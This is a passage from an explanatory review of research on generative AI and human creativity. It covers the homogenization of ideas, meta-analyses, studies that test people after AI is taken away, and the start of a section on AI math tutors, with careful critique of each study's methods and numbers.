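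Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to five. Both increases are small but unlikely to be due to chance. They equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone. Later papers sometimes misreport these percentages. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, for example, Wan and Kalman (2025) describe similarity itself as rising by 10.7%.

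The range of stories probably narrowed because writers stayed close to the AI ideas they received. Stories by people who had asked for an AI idea were about 5% more similar to that idea than unaided stories were to an AI idea on the same topic. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma in which each writer is better off using AI but readers as a whole get less variety.

### Students with and without ChatGPT

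Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025), in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, ran a similar comparison with 225 students at UK universities, whose average age was 29. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without ChatGPT. The students had ten minutes to write roughly 100 words on possible uses in the year 2097 for a printer that can print anything. A language model counted the uses in each answer (fluency) and the kinds of use (flexibility). Its counts agreed well with those of three human raters on a sample of 40 answers.

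On average, students with ChatGPT listed more uses and more kinds of use, made fewer language errors and finished sooner. Non-native English speakers benefited most. Native speakers who had used ChatGPT before worked faster with it but did not list significantly more uses or kinds of use.

Mei and colleagues also had students rate creative writing in general before the task and the exercise itself afterward. Students who used ChatGPT rated the exercise as easier and less effortful than creative writing in general, but also less enjoyable and less valuable. The ratings of students who wrote alone hardly changed, so the drop can't be explained by a dull exercise. Native speakers with ChatGPT experience were again an exception, with no clear change in any rating. Students who enjoy writing less may practice it less, which over a school year could matter more than thinking of a few extra uses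 for a printer, but one ten-minute session can't show whether that happens.

The study is less informative about variety. Mei and colleagues argue that ChatGPT did not narrow the range of ideas, because students who used it produced more distinct ideas as a group. But when each student lists more ideas, the group will usually have more distinct ideas in total, even if its members overlap more than before. The published totals are also inconsistent, with 344 distinct uses for unassisted students who were new to ChatGPT but only 313 for all unassisted students.

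### What the pooled results show

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task and the participants, so several teams have conducted meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes from many experiments. One meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants found that people working with generative AI outperformed people working without it on creative tasks (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). AI alone did about as well as people without AI (g = −0.05).

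Two other meta-analyses each cover one side of this result. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled experiments on creative performance. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled studies of homogenization. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect.

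| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Evidence | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 studies, 8,214 participants | Creative performance with AI | 21 comparisons, 2,798 participants | g = 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) |
| 28 studies, 8,214 participants | Diversity with AI | 6 comparisons, 1,017 participants | g = −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) |
| *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* | Creative performance with AI | 141 effects from 44 studies | g = 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81) |
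| De Rooij and Biskjaer | Similarity with AI | 61 effects from 19 studies | d = 0.334 |

People who used AI produced work that was more alike, according to both figures on variety. The figures have opposite signs only because one measures diversity and the other similarity. The difference in their size is harder to explain, but it probably has several causes.

The larger effect estimate, −0.86, rests on very little evidence. Its six comparisons come from only four studies, and leaving out one unusual comparison shrinks it to −0.66. The confidence interval also extends to −0.40, which is not far from the effect de Rooij and Biskjaer found.

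De Rooij and Biskjaer also covered a wider mix of tasks, including divergent thinking tests, idea generation, writing and visual art, according to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. The effect was strongest for idea generation, where people look for solutions to a defined problem such as improving public transportation. It was weaker for open-ended tests such as listing uses for a paperclip. This seems plausible, because a defined problem has fewer sensible answers and a chatbot is likely to suggest the same ones to many people.

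Some of the studies compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became widespread. Many people in the later period may not have used AI, which would make any effect of AI look smaller. The spread of the similarity scores could also matter, because when scores are tightly bunched, even a shift of less than one point in 100 can give a large effect size.

The estimate of 0.334 is probably the better general guide because it is based on far more evidence. The effect might be larger in a class where everyone works on the same specific problem. Neither figure measures how long the similarity lasts, although de Rooij and Biskjaer found tentative signs that it can continue after people stop using AI.

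### Who benefits

*Uneven Gains* found that AI helped non-experts more than experts, and general creative tasks more than specialized ones. Its average effect of 0.54 may be too high, because there were signs that studies finding a benefit were more likely to be published. The 28-study meta-analysis similarly found a clear gain for laypeople (g = 0.65) but none for people from business. Both results fit Doshi and Hauser's finding that the weakest writers gained most.

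The implications for students are less clear. In the 28-study meta-analysis, participants with an academic background, a category that includes university samples, did no better with AI than without it (g = −0.06), although students are usually novices in what they are studying and might be expected to gain a lot. These participants also showed a larger loss of diversity (g = −1.26). Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on diversity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to −2.34.

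*Can Generative AI influence creativity?*, a meta-analysis presented at a conference in April 2026, covered 12 experiments with students. It found a moderately strong effect in the studies that measured creativity with self-report questionnaires. Such self-reports are weak evidence about the students' work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, for example, raters saw an improvement in the stories, but the writers' ratings of their own stories did not show it.

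### Rewarding originality

People in these experiments often had little reason to avoid an obvious idea. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for creative stories. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether rewarding originality would make a difference. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use a chatbot at least once but could otherwise use it however they liked. The researchers promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality.

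Most participants who had a chatbot asked it for a complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up." Participants then changed the drafts considerably. On average, the chatbot's first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. On most of the embedding measures, the submitted texts were still more alike than texts by people who wrote alone.

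Rewarding originality reduced the similarity further. Among people who wrote camera pitches with AI, those competing on originality produced more varied texts, by six of seven embedding measures, than those rewarded for quality. The results for stories mostly pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant, perhaps because that experiment was half the size. Even with the originality bonus, texts written with AI were less varied than texts people wrote alone.

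People offered the originality bonus kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. In the camera experiment, the median share of three-word phrases that came from the chatbot was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus. Writing more elaborate prompts seemed to help less. In the story experiment, people who competed on originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Much of the variety therefore probably came from people's own editing, although the researchers did not control how much anyone edited.

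Jo and Raghavan suggest that teachers worried about over-reliance could reward originality and personal voice in their grading. The idea is reasonable, but in the experiment only the most original entries could win the originality bonus, whereas anyone whose work was good enough could earn the quality bonus. Some of the effect may therefore come from competition, and a few marks for originality might have less effect. Texts written for the originality bonus also scored somewhat lower on organization and technique or, for the pitches, on clarity and information.

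### Giving people different AI ideas

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were alike because everyone's AI ideas came from the same prompt. They ran that prompt 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 90.99 out of 100. They then had a language model create ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and literary tastes, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. They generated 30 plots from each persona, and plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.93.

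When people wrote stories with access to these more varied plots, their stories were as diverse as those by people writing alone. Some evidence suggested that the stories were even more diverse when writers received a single plot. Whether using AI homogenizes people's work therefore depends partly on how similar the suggestions given to different people are.

The personas may not fully explain why the plots were more varied. Wan and Kalman used GPT-4 for the original prompt and the newer GPT-4o for the personas. They also asked each persona for a list of plots instead of one plot at a time, and a model can avoid repeating itself when it writes a list.

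An ordinary class probably resembles the original experiment more closely. Thirty students with the same assignment are likely to type similar requests, and few will think to ask Carlos. A teacher could give each student a different starting point, but some of the variety would then come from the teacher.

### Which part of the work people do

Variety also depends on which part of the work people keep. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by passing stories along chains of contributors. One contributor planned a story, another wrote it, another reviewed it and another revised it, and the chain then repeated the review and revision. Some chains used a different person for each step, and others used a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo for each. In all, 333 people took part, and the chains produced 427 versions of stories.

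Raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. But the all-AI stories were much more alike. The average distance between them was 0.19, compared with 0.53 for the all-human stories. Two separate AI chains, for example, produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. The revisions help explain the difference, because people more often cut parts of a story or changed the role those parts played in the plot, while the AI mostly reworded existing text or added detail.

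Li and colleagues then gave people just one role in an otherwise automated writing process. Final stories were most varied when people did the revising (0.40) or the planning (0.36). Stories were less varied when people wrote the draft from an AI plan (0.28), and stories that people only reviewed were hardly more varied than all-AI stories (0.21). Human plans and human drafts added similar amounts of variety at first, but later AI revisions removed more of the variety that came from the drafts. A plan seems to influence what a story is about, which AI rewording largely leaves unchanged.

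The researchers recommend that people do the planning, because human revision increased variety but somewhat reduced creativity. Stories revised by people had the lowest average rating of the mixed chains (4.54), but the differences among those chains were not statistically significant, so the reduction in creativity is uncertain. The relay also differs from schoolwork, where the same student usually plans, writes and revises. A student who has planned a story may defend the plan against an AI revision, which someone who worked only on an earlier stage of the relay can't do.

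Other experiments suggest that the early stages matter. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Doshi, Hauser and other researchers discuss their own work, including an experiment modeled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Captions were less varied when people used AI to generate them. When people used AI only to choose among human-written captions, the results were about as varied as those produced without AI. In a separate story-writing experiment, people who came up with the ideas themselves and let AI draft the text produced more varied stories than people who worked with AI throughout, and raters thought their stories were better.

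Here, the invented schoolboy Tom would think of the landline and the answering machine himself before asking for help with the prose. His class's stories would probably stay more varied. He would still miss some practice in writing and revising, which these experiments did not measure.

### A human crowd and AI on practical problems

Stories are a limited test of innovation, which requires an idea that people can use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also describes an experiment on the circular economy, the reuse of materials that would otherwise become waste. The researchers compared solutions that a crowd proposed without AI to those that one person produced by repeatedly prompting a language model.

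Independent evaluators found the human crowd's ideas, such as interlocking bricks made from foundry dust and waste plastic, more novel than the solutions made with AI. But they rated the solutions made with AI higher for overall quality, strategic viability, and financial and environmental value. When the person told the model after each answer to tackle a different problem and propose a different solution, the results were about as novel as the crowd's and still scored higher on quality and viability.

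This result is encouraging for using AI in innovation, and it shows that a person can get more varied ideas by asking for them. But evaluators were judging proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could build the bricks or would buy them. It also compared many people with one person using AI. That differs from a class where every student uses AI, because students may each ask for something different and still get overlapping answers.

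### When the best idea matters most

Sometimes the average idea matters less than the best one. A class that will build only one of its designs, for example, needs one very good design. AI could improve the average design and still leave the class worse off if it made the best one worse.

Suppose the quality of ideas without AI follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI raises the average by 0.27, as in the 28-study meta-analysis, and reduces the standard deviation by 20%, to 0.8. The 20% is an assumption, not a finding. If the ideas are independent, the expected quality of the best one is:

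expected best = average + standard deviation × *e*(*n*)

Here *e*(*n*) is the expected best of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. *e*(*n*) is 0.85 for 3 ideas and 2.04 for 30. With AI, the expected best of 3 ideas is 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.95, and of 30 ideas is 0.27 + 0.8 × 2.04 = 1.90.

| Number of ideas | Expected best without AI | Expected best with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
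| 7 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.90 |

A student choosing among three ideas would do better with AI, while a class choosing among 30 would do better without it. Working with and without AI would give equal results at about seven ideas. Beyond that, the chance of an outstanding idea depends more on how much the ideas vary in quality than on their average quality.

The result for 30 ideas is sensitive to the assumptions. If AI reduced the spread by only 10%, the expected best of 30 would be 2.11, slightly higher than without AI. It would also be slightly higher, at 2.17, if the spread fell by 20% but the average rose by 0.54, the figure from *Uneven Gains*.

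The findings on homogenization don't show which assumption is right, because they concern variety of meaning and the calculation uses spread in quality. Thirty completely different designs could be equally mediocre, and thirty versions of the same design could range from excellent to useless, depending on how carefully students worked them out. Doshi and Hauser's results give some reason to expect a smaller spread in quality, since AI improved the weakest writers' stories and made little difference to the strongest writers'.

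The formula treats the 30 ideas as separate attempts, so it misses another way that similarity of meaning could matter. If ten students hand in versions of the same idea and it has a basic flaw, all ten will probably fail. The class then has fewer real chances of finding something outstanding, even if the spread in quality hasn't changed.

### A score for the student and the AI together

These experiments rate work that a person and an AI system made together. A higher rating could mean that the person had better ideas, chose well among the AI's ideas, or pasted in the AI's answer. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, 27% of the students assigned to ChatGPT said they had relied on it entirely. These students scored higher than those who edited its answers or worked back and forth with it, and the students who used no AI scored lowest. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how creative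 each student was.

The other students might still have learned something from being more involved, but the experiment did not test students without AI afterwards. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied both people's designs and their creative thinking. They found that generative AI supported the designs, but that using it briefly did not broadly change how creatively people thought, which grading the designs alone would not have shown.

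## Experiments that take the AI away

In a few experiments, people did creative tasks with AI and then took tests without it. In most of them, people who had used AI came up with about as many ideas on their own afterward as people who hadn't, and the ideas were about as good. There is weaker evidence that the AI users' ideas stayed more similar to one another. In one pair of experiments, people did worse on their own after an AI system coached them. The participants were all adults, and they used AI in five sessions at most.

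### A week with ChatGPT and a test a month later

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 college students from 31 majors, with an average age of about 22. Every day for a week, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a pen, and unlimited time to propose new functions for a product, such as virtual reality glasses. The researchers randomly assigned 31 students to use ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, while the other 30 (the controls) always worked alone. Nobody had ChatGPT on days 1 and 7, or on day 30, when everyone listed uses for a sponge.

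Two raters who did not know which students had used ChatGPT scored each use for novelty, and the researchers added up each student's scores. The researchers also used embeddings to measure how similar the answers within each group were, with higher numbers meaning more similar. The table gives the results for the task of listing uses.

| Day | Novelty, controls | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, controls | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
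|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all alone) | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 30.77 | 41.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 28.37 | 40.58 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 17.17 | 35.32 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 18.17 | 41.44 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 (all alone) | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (all alone) | 2.40 | 2.56 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Scores can be compared only within a day, because the objects changed. The ChatGPT group scored well above the controls on novelty every day it had ChatGPT. Its lead more than doubled between day 2 and day 6 because the controls' score fell by half while its own hardly changed. The controls may have tired of the task, or the later objects may have been harder without help. The ChatGPT group's product proposals also got higher ratings for creativity, writing and likely market success.

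On day 7 most of the lead was gone. The former ChatGPT users scored 17.60 for novelty and the controls 13.02, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if ChatGPT had no lasting effect). The two groups scored almost the same for the usefulness of their ideas (26.73 against 27.27) and the number of kinds of use (5.71 against 5.80). In the product task, the former ChatGPT users got slightly higher ratings on every measure. Liu and colleagues write that none of the day 7 differences was significant, but one of their tables shows that the former ChatGPT users scored significantly higher for the usefulness of their product ideas (p = 0.021). This group had been slightly ahead on day 1, before anyone used ChatGPT, so its small leads on day 7 are weak evidence of a benefit.

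The former ChatGPT users did no worse than the controls, so their return to baseline was not a loss of creative skill. Liu and colleagues describe the result as creativity reverting to baseline, but they also raise the possibility of "skill degradation" in their discussion. The controls had five more days of unaided practice, which gave them no measurable advantage, although a few short tasks are not much practice.

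The blogger birolbaskan recounts in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* that the study went viral with the much stronger claim that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the previous six months might have suffered permanent harm. Nothing in the experiment supports this claim.

It doesn't rule out a smaller loss either. With about 30 students in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.7, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The day 7 difference in novelty works out at about d = 0.5 in favor of the former ChatGPT users, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 1.0, so a loss of novelty seems unlikely. For usefulness, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

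The results for day 30 are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, the groups did not differ significantly in novelty, and the averages of 2.56 for the former ChatGPT users and 2.40 for the controls seem to agree. But in another table, the former ChatGPT users are ahead by 3.69 (p = 0.038). The averages are probably per idea, while the 3.69 is a difference between students' totals. The former ChatGPT users listed an average of 5.39 kinds of use for the sponge and the controls 4.27. Multiplying these by the averages per idea gives rough totals of 13.8 and 10.2, a difference of 3.6, which is close to the published figure. If so, the former ChatGPT users had more ideas, but their ideas were about as novel as the controls'. Under either interpretation, the former ChatGPT users showed no loss of novelty a month later.

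### Did the students' ideas stay alike?

Liu and colleagues were most worried by the similarity of students' answers. When students used ChatGPT, their answers were more alike than the controls' by between 0.09 and 0.16 on the embedding scale. On day 30, without ChatGPT, the former users' answers were still more alike (0.39 against 0.33), a difference the researchers report was very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.001). A count of the word sequences that answers shared showed the same pattern.

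This is probably the most interesting result in the study, and also one of the least secure. If the researchers' test treated the 465 pairs among 31 students as separate evidence, the p-value greatly overstates the strength of the result. The pattern over time is also odd. If ChatGPT's effect wears off, the gap should be larger the day after students stop using it than three weeks later, but it was 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30. The researchers also plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map and measured the area each group covered. The two groups' lists of uses covered equal areas on day 7 (0.22), but the former ChatGPT users' lists covered less on day 30 (0.15 against 0.23).

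This could happen without any change in how students think. If the former ChatGPT users wrote longer lists on day 30, their answers had more chances to overlap. The sponge task was also part of a follow-up survey, not the laboratory experiment, so if students answered it at home, some may have asked ChatGPT. And the researchers controlled what students used for the experiment's tasks, but that did not control what they used for coursework in the three weeks between.

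Liu and colleagues write that students gave "AI-like responses" without AI, but they measured how similar the students' answers were to one another. Comparing those answers with ChatGPT's own list of uses for a sponge would have been a more direct test. If the effect is real, students can't simply have been repeating ChatGPT's answers, since nobody had asked it about a sponge during the experiment. They may instead have picked up patterns from its answers, such as (to invent two examples) always starting with art projects or always suggesting that the object could be a doorstop, which would be a subtler effect than a loss of ability.

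### After AI ideas and AI coaching

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested whether the kind of help matters. They ran two preregistered experiments, committing to their main analysis in advance. They recruited adults in the US and UK, not specifically students, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In both experiments, people did three rounds with or without AI, played the computer game Snake for one minute to take their minds off the task, and then worked alone.

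In the first experiment, 460 people had two minutes per round to list creative uses for an object, such as a tire or a shoe. One group had no help. Another saw seven uses written by the language model GPT-4o. The third saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as substituting a part or combining the object with something else. A program trained on human ratings scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

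Neither kind of help made people's ideas more original while they had it. This is unusual among experiments in which people can use AI, and it happened seemingly because people used little of the help. Many apparently preferred to think of their own ideas. GPT-4o's ideas, shown seven per round, scored 3.25 on average. People who saw them submitted just over five ideas per round, and these scored nearly half a point lower on average, so copying the list would have given them more and better ideas.

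In the final round, the people who had seen strategies gave less original ideas than those who had had no help (p = 0.009). The people who had seen ideas did not differ significantly from either group. All three groups listed about the same number of uses. Each person's list in the strategies group was also less varied in meaning than the lists of people who had had no help (p = 0.017).

That last result concerns variety within one person's list. To look for homogenization across people, Kumar and colleagues also repeatedly drew seven ideas at random from different people in each group. They report that the strategies group's ideas were more alike in the final round, but give no significance test for that comparison. The groups had not differed on this measure in the first three rounds, even though everyone in the ideas group drew on the same pool of AI suggestions.

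The second experiment gave 640 people word puzzles from the Remote Associates Test, with one minute for each. In the first three rounds, some people saw GPT-4o's answer. Others got guidance from GPT-4o: a list of words associated with each of the puzzle's three words and encouragement to look for connections. Everyone then worked on two puzzles alone.

People who saw the answers did best while they had them. Working alone, they did about as well as people who had never had help (p = 0.682), but people who had received guidance were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Each person had only two problems, so this is roughly one fewer correct answer for every five people. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the analysis seems to have wrongly treated each person's two answers as independent. The published statistics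 imply about 1,260 observations from 640 people.

Teachers would probably have predicted the opposite, since giving hints instead of answers is ordinary good practice. The "coach" in these experiments, however, was a block of text that couldn't respond to what people wrote, and in the word puzzles nobody found out whether their answers were right. Reading the text took time and attention, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been more tired by the end. They also suggest that having many associations in mind could hinder the sudden insight that these puzzles often need. People who have just spent three minutes reading lists of associated words may still be searching for such lists a minute later, when they have to solve a puzzle.

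The results are good evidence that one kind of AI help can make people briefly worse at a task, and that help that looks more educational isn't automatically safer. They are much weaker evidence of a loss of ability, because a one-minute break is too short to distinguish that from tiredness or a passing habit. The finding that ready-made ideas did no harm also deserves some caution, because people who mostly ignored the AI's ideas had little chance to become dependent on them.

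### Designers after 25 minutes with ChatGPT

*Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover experiment, in which each person works both with and without AI and so serves as their own comparison. The researchers recruited 36 mostly young people with some graphic design experience, mainly from a college community. Each participant had 25 minutes to design a social media advertisement with ChatGPT's image generator and 25 minutes to design one without AI. A randomly chosen half used ChatGPT first. Raters judged the ads made with ChatGPT more creative and weirder, but no more useful.

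Right after each session, participants took two tests without AI. They had two minutes to list uses for each of two objects, and three minutes to solve anagrams, such as turning *lamp* into *palm*. On average, having just used ChatGPT made no significant difference to their results on either test. Their mood and confidence in their abilities didn't differ significantly either.

The 12 people who had never designed with generative AI did better after using ChatGPT. They listed an average of 14.3 uses after the ChatGPT session and 12.5 after the other, and more kinds of use (12.3 against 10.2). The researchers suggest that new users saw unfamiliar ideas that got them thinking. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the team had planned to compare people by level of design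 skill, but dropped that plan and then compared them by native language and experience with AI. With two ways of dividing 36 people and several outcomes for each, a couple of significant results could easily be due to chance.

The crossover design also has an important weakness here, because it works only if the effect of the first session has worn off by the second. Half the participants took their "without AI" test less than an hour after using ChatGPT, with a break of one to three minutes between sessions. If ChatGPT had changed their thinking for the whole afternoon, it would have affected both scores, and comparing them would have hidden part of the change. The experiment can show that 25 minutes with ChatGPT has no large effect that appears at once and then fades, but it is badly suited to finding one that lasts.

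### Brain recordings and the last 18 writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment that took AI away, though it did not measure creativity as such. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Only 18 people took part in a fourth session, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote without ChatGPT and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The four sessions took place over four months.

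During the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are linked. They felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When people from this group wrote without AI in the fourth session, they still had lower connectivity in two frequency bands. The researchers interpreted this as under-engagement and called the accumulated harm "cognitive debt."

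The evidence that people think less hard after they stop using ChatGPT is weak, although such an effect would be a serious finding for creativity too. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The fourth session had about 18. It also reused essay prompts, so the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time, but on a familiar topic. No comparison group wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so the effect of losing ChatGPT can't be separated from the effect of repeating a topic.

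The reporting is also inconsistent. In the results section, the people who had lost ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had gained it, but in the discussion they quoted them less accurately. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the brain measure is relative. A "significant connection" is one that is stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them does not necessarily have weaker brain activity. Lower connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or less motivation.

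Their strongest objection may be that people who used a search engine quoted their own essays as well as people who used no tools. If handing work to a tool builds up a debt, the search engine users should have built up some of it too. ChatGPT users may have had trouble quoting their essays just because they hadn't written the sentences.

Kosmyna has warned against reading too much into the study, telling Scientific American that it did not show "dumbness in the brain." The magazine's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* notes that the study cannot address whether habitual use changes thinking in the long term. The fourth session didn't test whether the former ChatGPT users had fewer or less original ideas than anyone else, so for students' creativity it is best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment.

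### Does the similarity last in other studies?

In their meta-analysis of homogenization, De Rooij and Biskjaer looked separately at studies that gave people a new creative task after they had worked with AI, and found that the later work still tended to be more alike. According to Dolan, they described a possible "rub-off" effect on how people generate ideas. They compared it to fixation.

This makes Liu's result on similarity more believable, but perhaps not by much. The subset was small and may have included Liu's experiment, in which case the two findings are partly the same evidence. De Rooij and Biskjaer say only that homogenization "may persist," and they stress that they have not shown that AI reduces creativity. An average over several studies also can't show how long the effect lasts when some of them test people minutes after they stop using AI.

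### Which explanations fit the results

If AI harms creativity by taking away practice, people should have fewer or weaker ideas once it is gone. This didn't happen to Liu's students or to the people in Kumar's experiments who got ready-made ideas or answers, even though that second group had the most thinking done for them. Only the people who still had to find the answer themselves did worse, which is hard to explain by lost practice.

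This is weak evidence against the account, because a week of short sessions with ChatGPT is very little compared with an adult's decades of practice. The account's strongest predictions are about children who are still learning and habits that last for years, and these experiments studied neither.

Fixation fits Liu's results better, since the former ChatGPT users did no worse than the controls on day 30 but had more similar ideas. But fixation on a particular example should fade when the topic changes, and the ideas of Liu's students were still more alike when they turned to a new object. People may also become fixated on a method. In Kumar's strategies group, an effect also carried over to a new object, perhaps because a strategy such as "combine it with something else" applies to both shoes and tires.

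Kumar's participants showed no significant aftereffect from seeing AI's ideas, but Liu's students, who could ask ChatGPT for ideas, apparently did. The difference could be due to the amount of exposure, which was five days in Liu's study and six minutes in Kumar's. It could also be that Liu's students asked for approaches as well as ideas, or that one of the results is a fluke.

If AI removes useful difficulty, people who use it should do better work during practice and worse work later. Liu's students and Kumar's answer group did better during practice but not worse later. The guidance group had no clear advantage over people without help while they had the hints, and did worse afterward. A harder task doesn't necessarily teach people more, especially when nobody tells them whether they are getting it right.

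Liu's experiment also allows a small test of the claim that people who use AI stop judging their own work. Every day, students picked the use on their list that they thought was most creative, and the researchers compared its score with that of the highest-scoring use on the list. On day 7, the former ChatGPT users' picks scored an average of 1.03 points below their best use on novelty, and the controls' picks 0.97 points below, which is practically the same. Choosing among half a dozen uses for an object is much easier than noticing that a story drags in the middle, so the test might miss a real decline.

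People in all of Kumar's groups rated themselves as less creative at the end than at the beginning. In the word puzzles, the drop was more than twice as large after AI guidance as with no help. The people who had AI guidance also did worse, but lower confidence may not have been the cause, since they may have lost confidence because they found the puzzles hard.

There is modest support for the more hopeful idea that AI's suggestions serve as starting points. The new users in Fu's experiment listed more kinds of use after working with ChatGPT, and Liu's former users had a nearly significant lead in novelty on day 7. But nobody in these experiments showed a clear and lasting improvement, even after a week of seeing dozens of unusual ideas from ChatGPT. Seeing good answers evidently doesn't teach people to produce them, at least not that quickly.

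### What no experiment has tested

The fear about AI in schools is that children who grow up with it will never learn to come up with ideas. Testing this would require following pupils for a year or more, some using AI and some not, and regularly measuring what they can do without it. As of December 2026, no such study of creativity seems to have appeared. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) covers claims that creativity declines with repeated AI use, but the cumulative decline it describes is predicted by theoretical models. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that researchers have focused too much on what AI adds to people's work and too little on how it may reduce their ability. They outline ways to study such a loss, which suggests that this research is still at an early stage.

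The evidence covering the longest period concerns memory. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they did worse on later supervised questions about what they had retained. This makes a slow loss of creative ability more plausible. But forgetting material is different from losing the ability to think of new ideas, and a comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT may also reflect other changes in students' lives.

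A year-long experiment would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a small effect of d = 0.2 would take about 390 pupils per group, compared with Liu's 30. If researchers assigned whole classes, they would need more, because classmates tend to resemble one another. With 25 pupils in a class and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between classes, the number would rise by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, to roughly 1,300 pupils, or 53 classes, in each group. A small effect would be worth looking for, since a slight loss each year could add up over a childhood.

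Making such a study large enough may be easier than keeping the comparison group from using AI. A school can keep AI out of its classrooms but not out of pupils' homes, so the comparison group would probably use it too, which would make any effect of AI look smaller than it is. Researchers could instead compare two ways of using AI, for example by having some classes always write down their own ideas before they open a chatbot. Teachers could act on the results, although the study would not show what AI does to children compared with having none.

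The tests would also need to go beyond listing uses for an object and solving word puzzles. None of these experiments asked people to work on one idea for weeks after losing access to AI, which a student who can still list uses for a sponge may or may not be able to do.

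## Experiments on AI tutors, homework help and essay writing

AI could also weaken creativity indirectly by reducing what students learn, because new ideas in a subject draw on knowledge and skill in it. Researchers have tested AI's effect on learning far more often than its effect on creativity. Students who got answers or finished text from AI have often learned less than other students, while those who got explanations or hints have mostly learned as much, and sometimes more.

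### Answers and hints in mathematics classes

In the best-known experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. PNAS published their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

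About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

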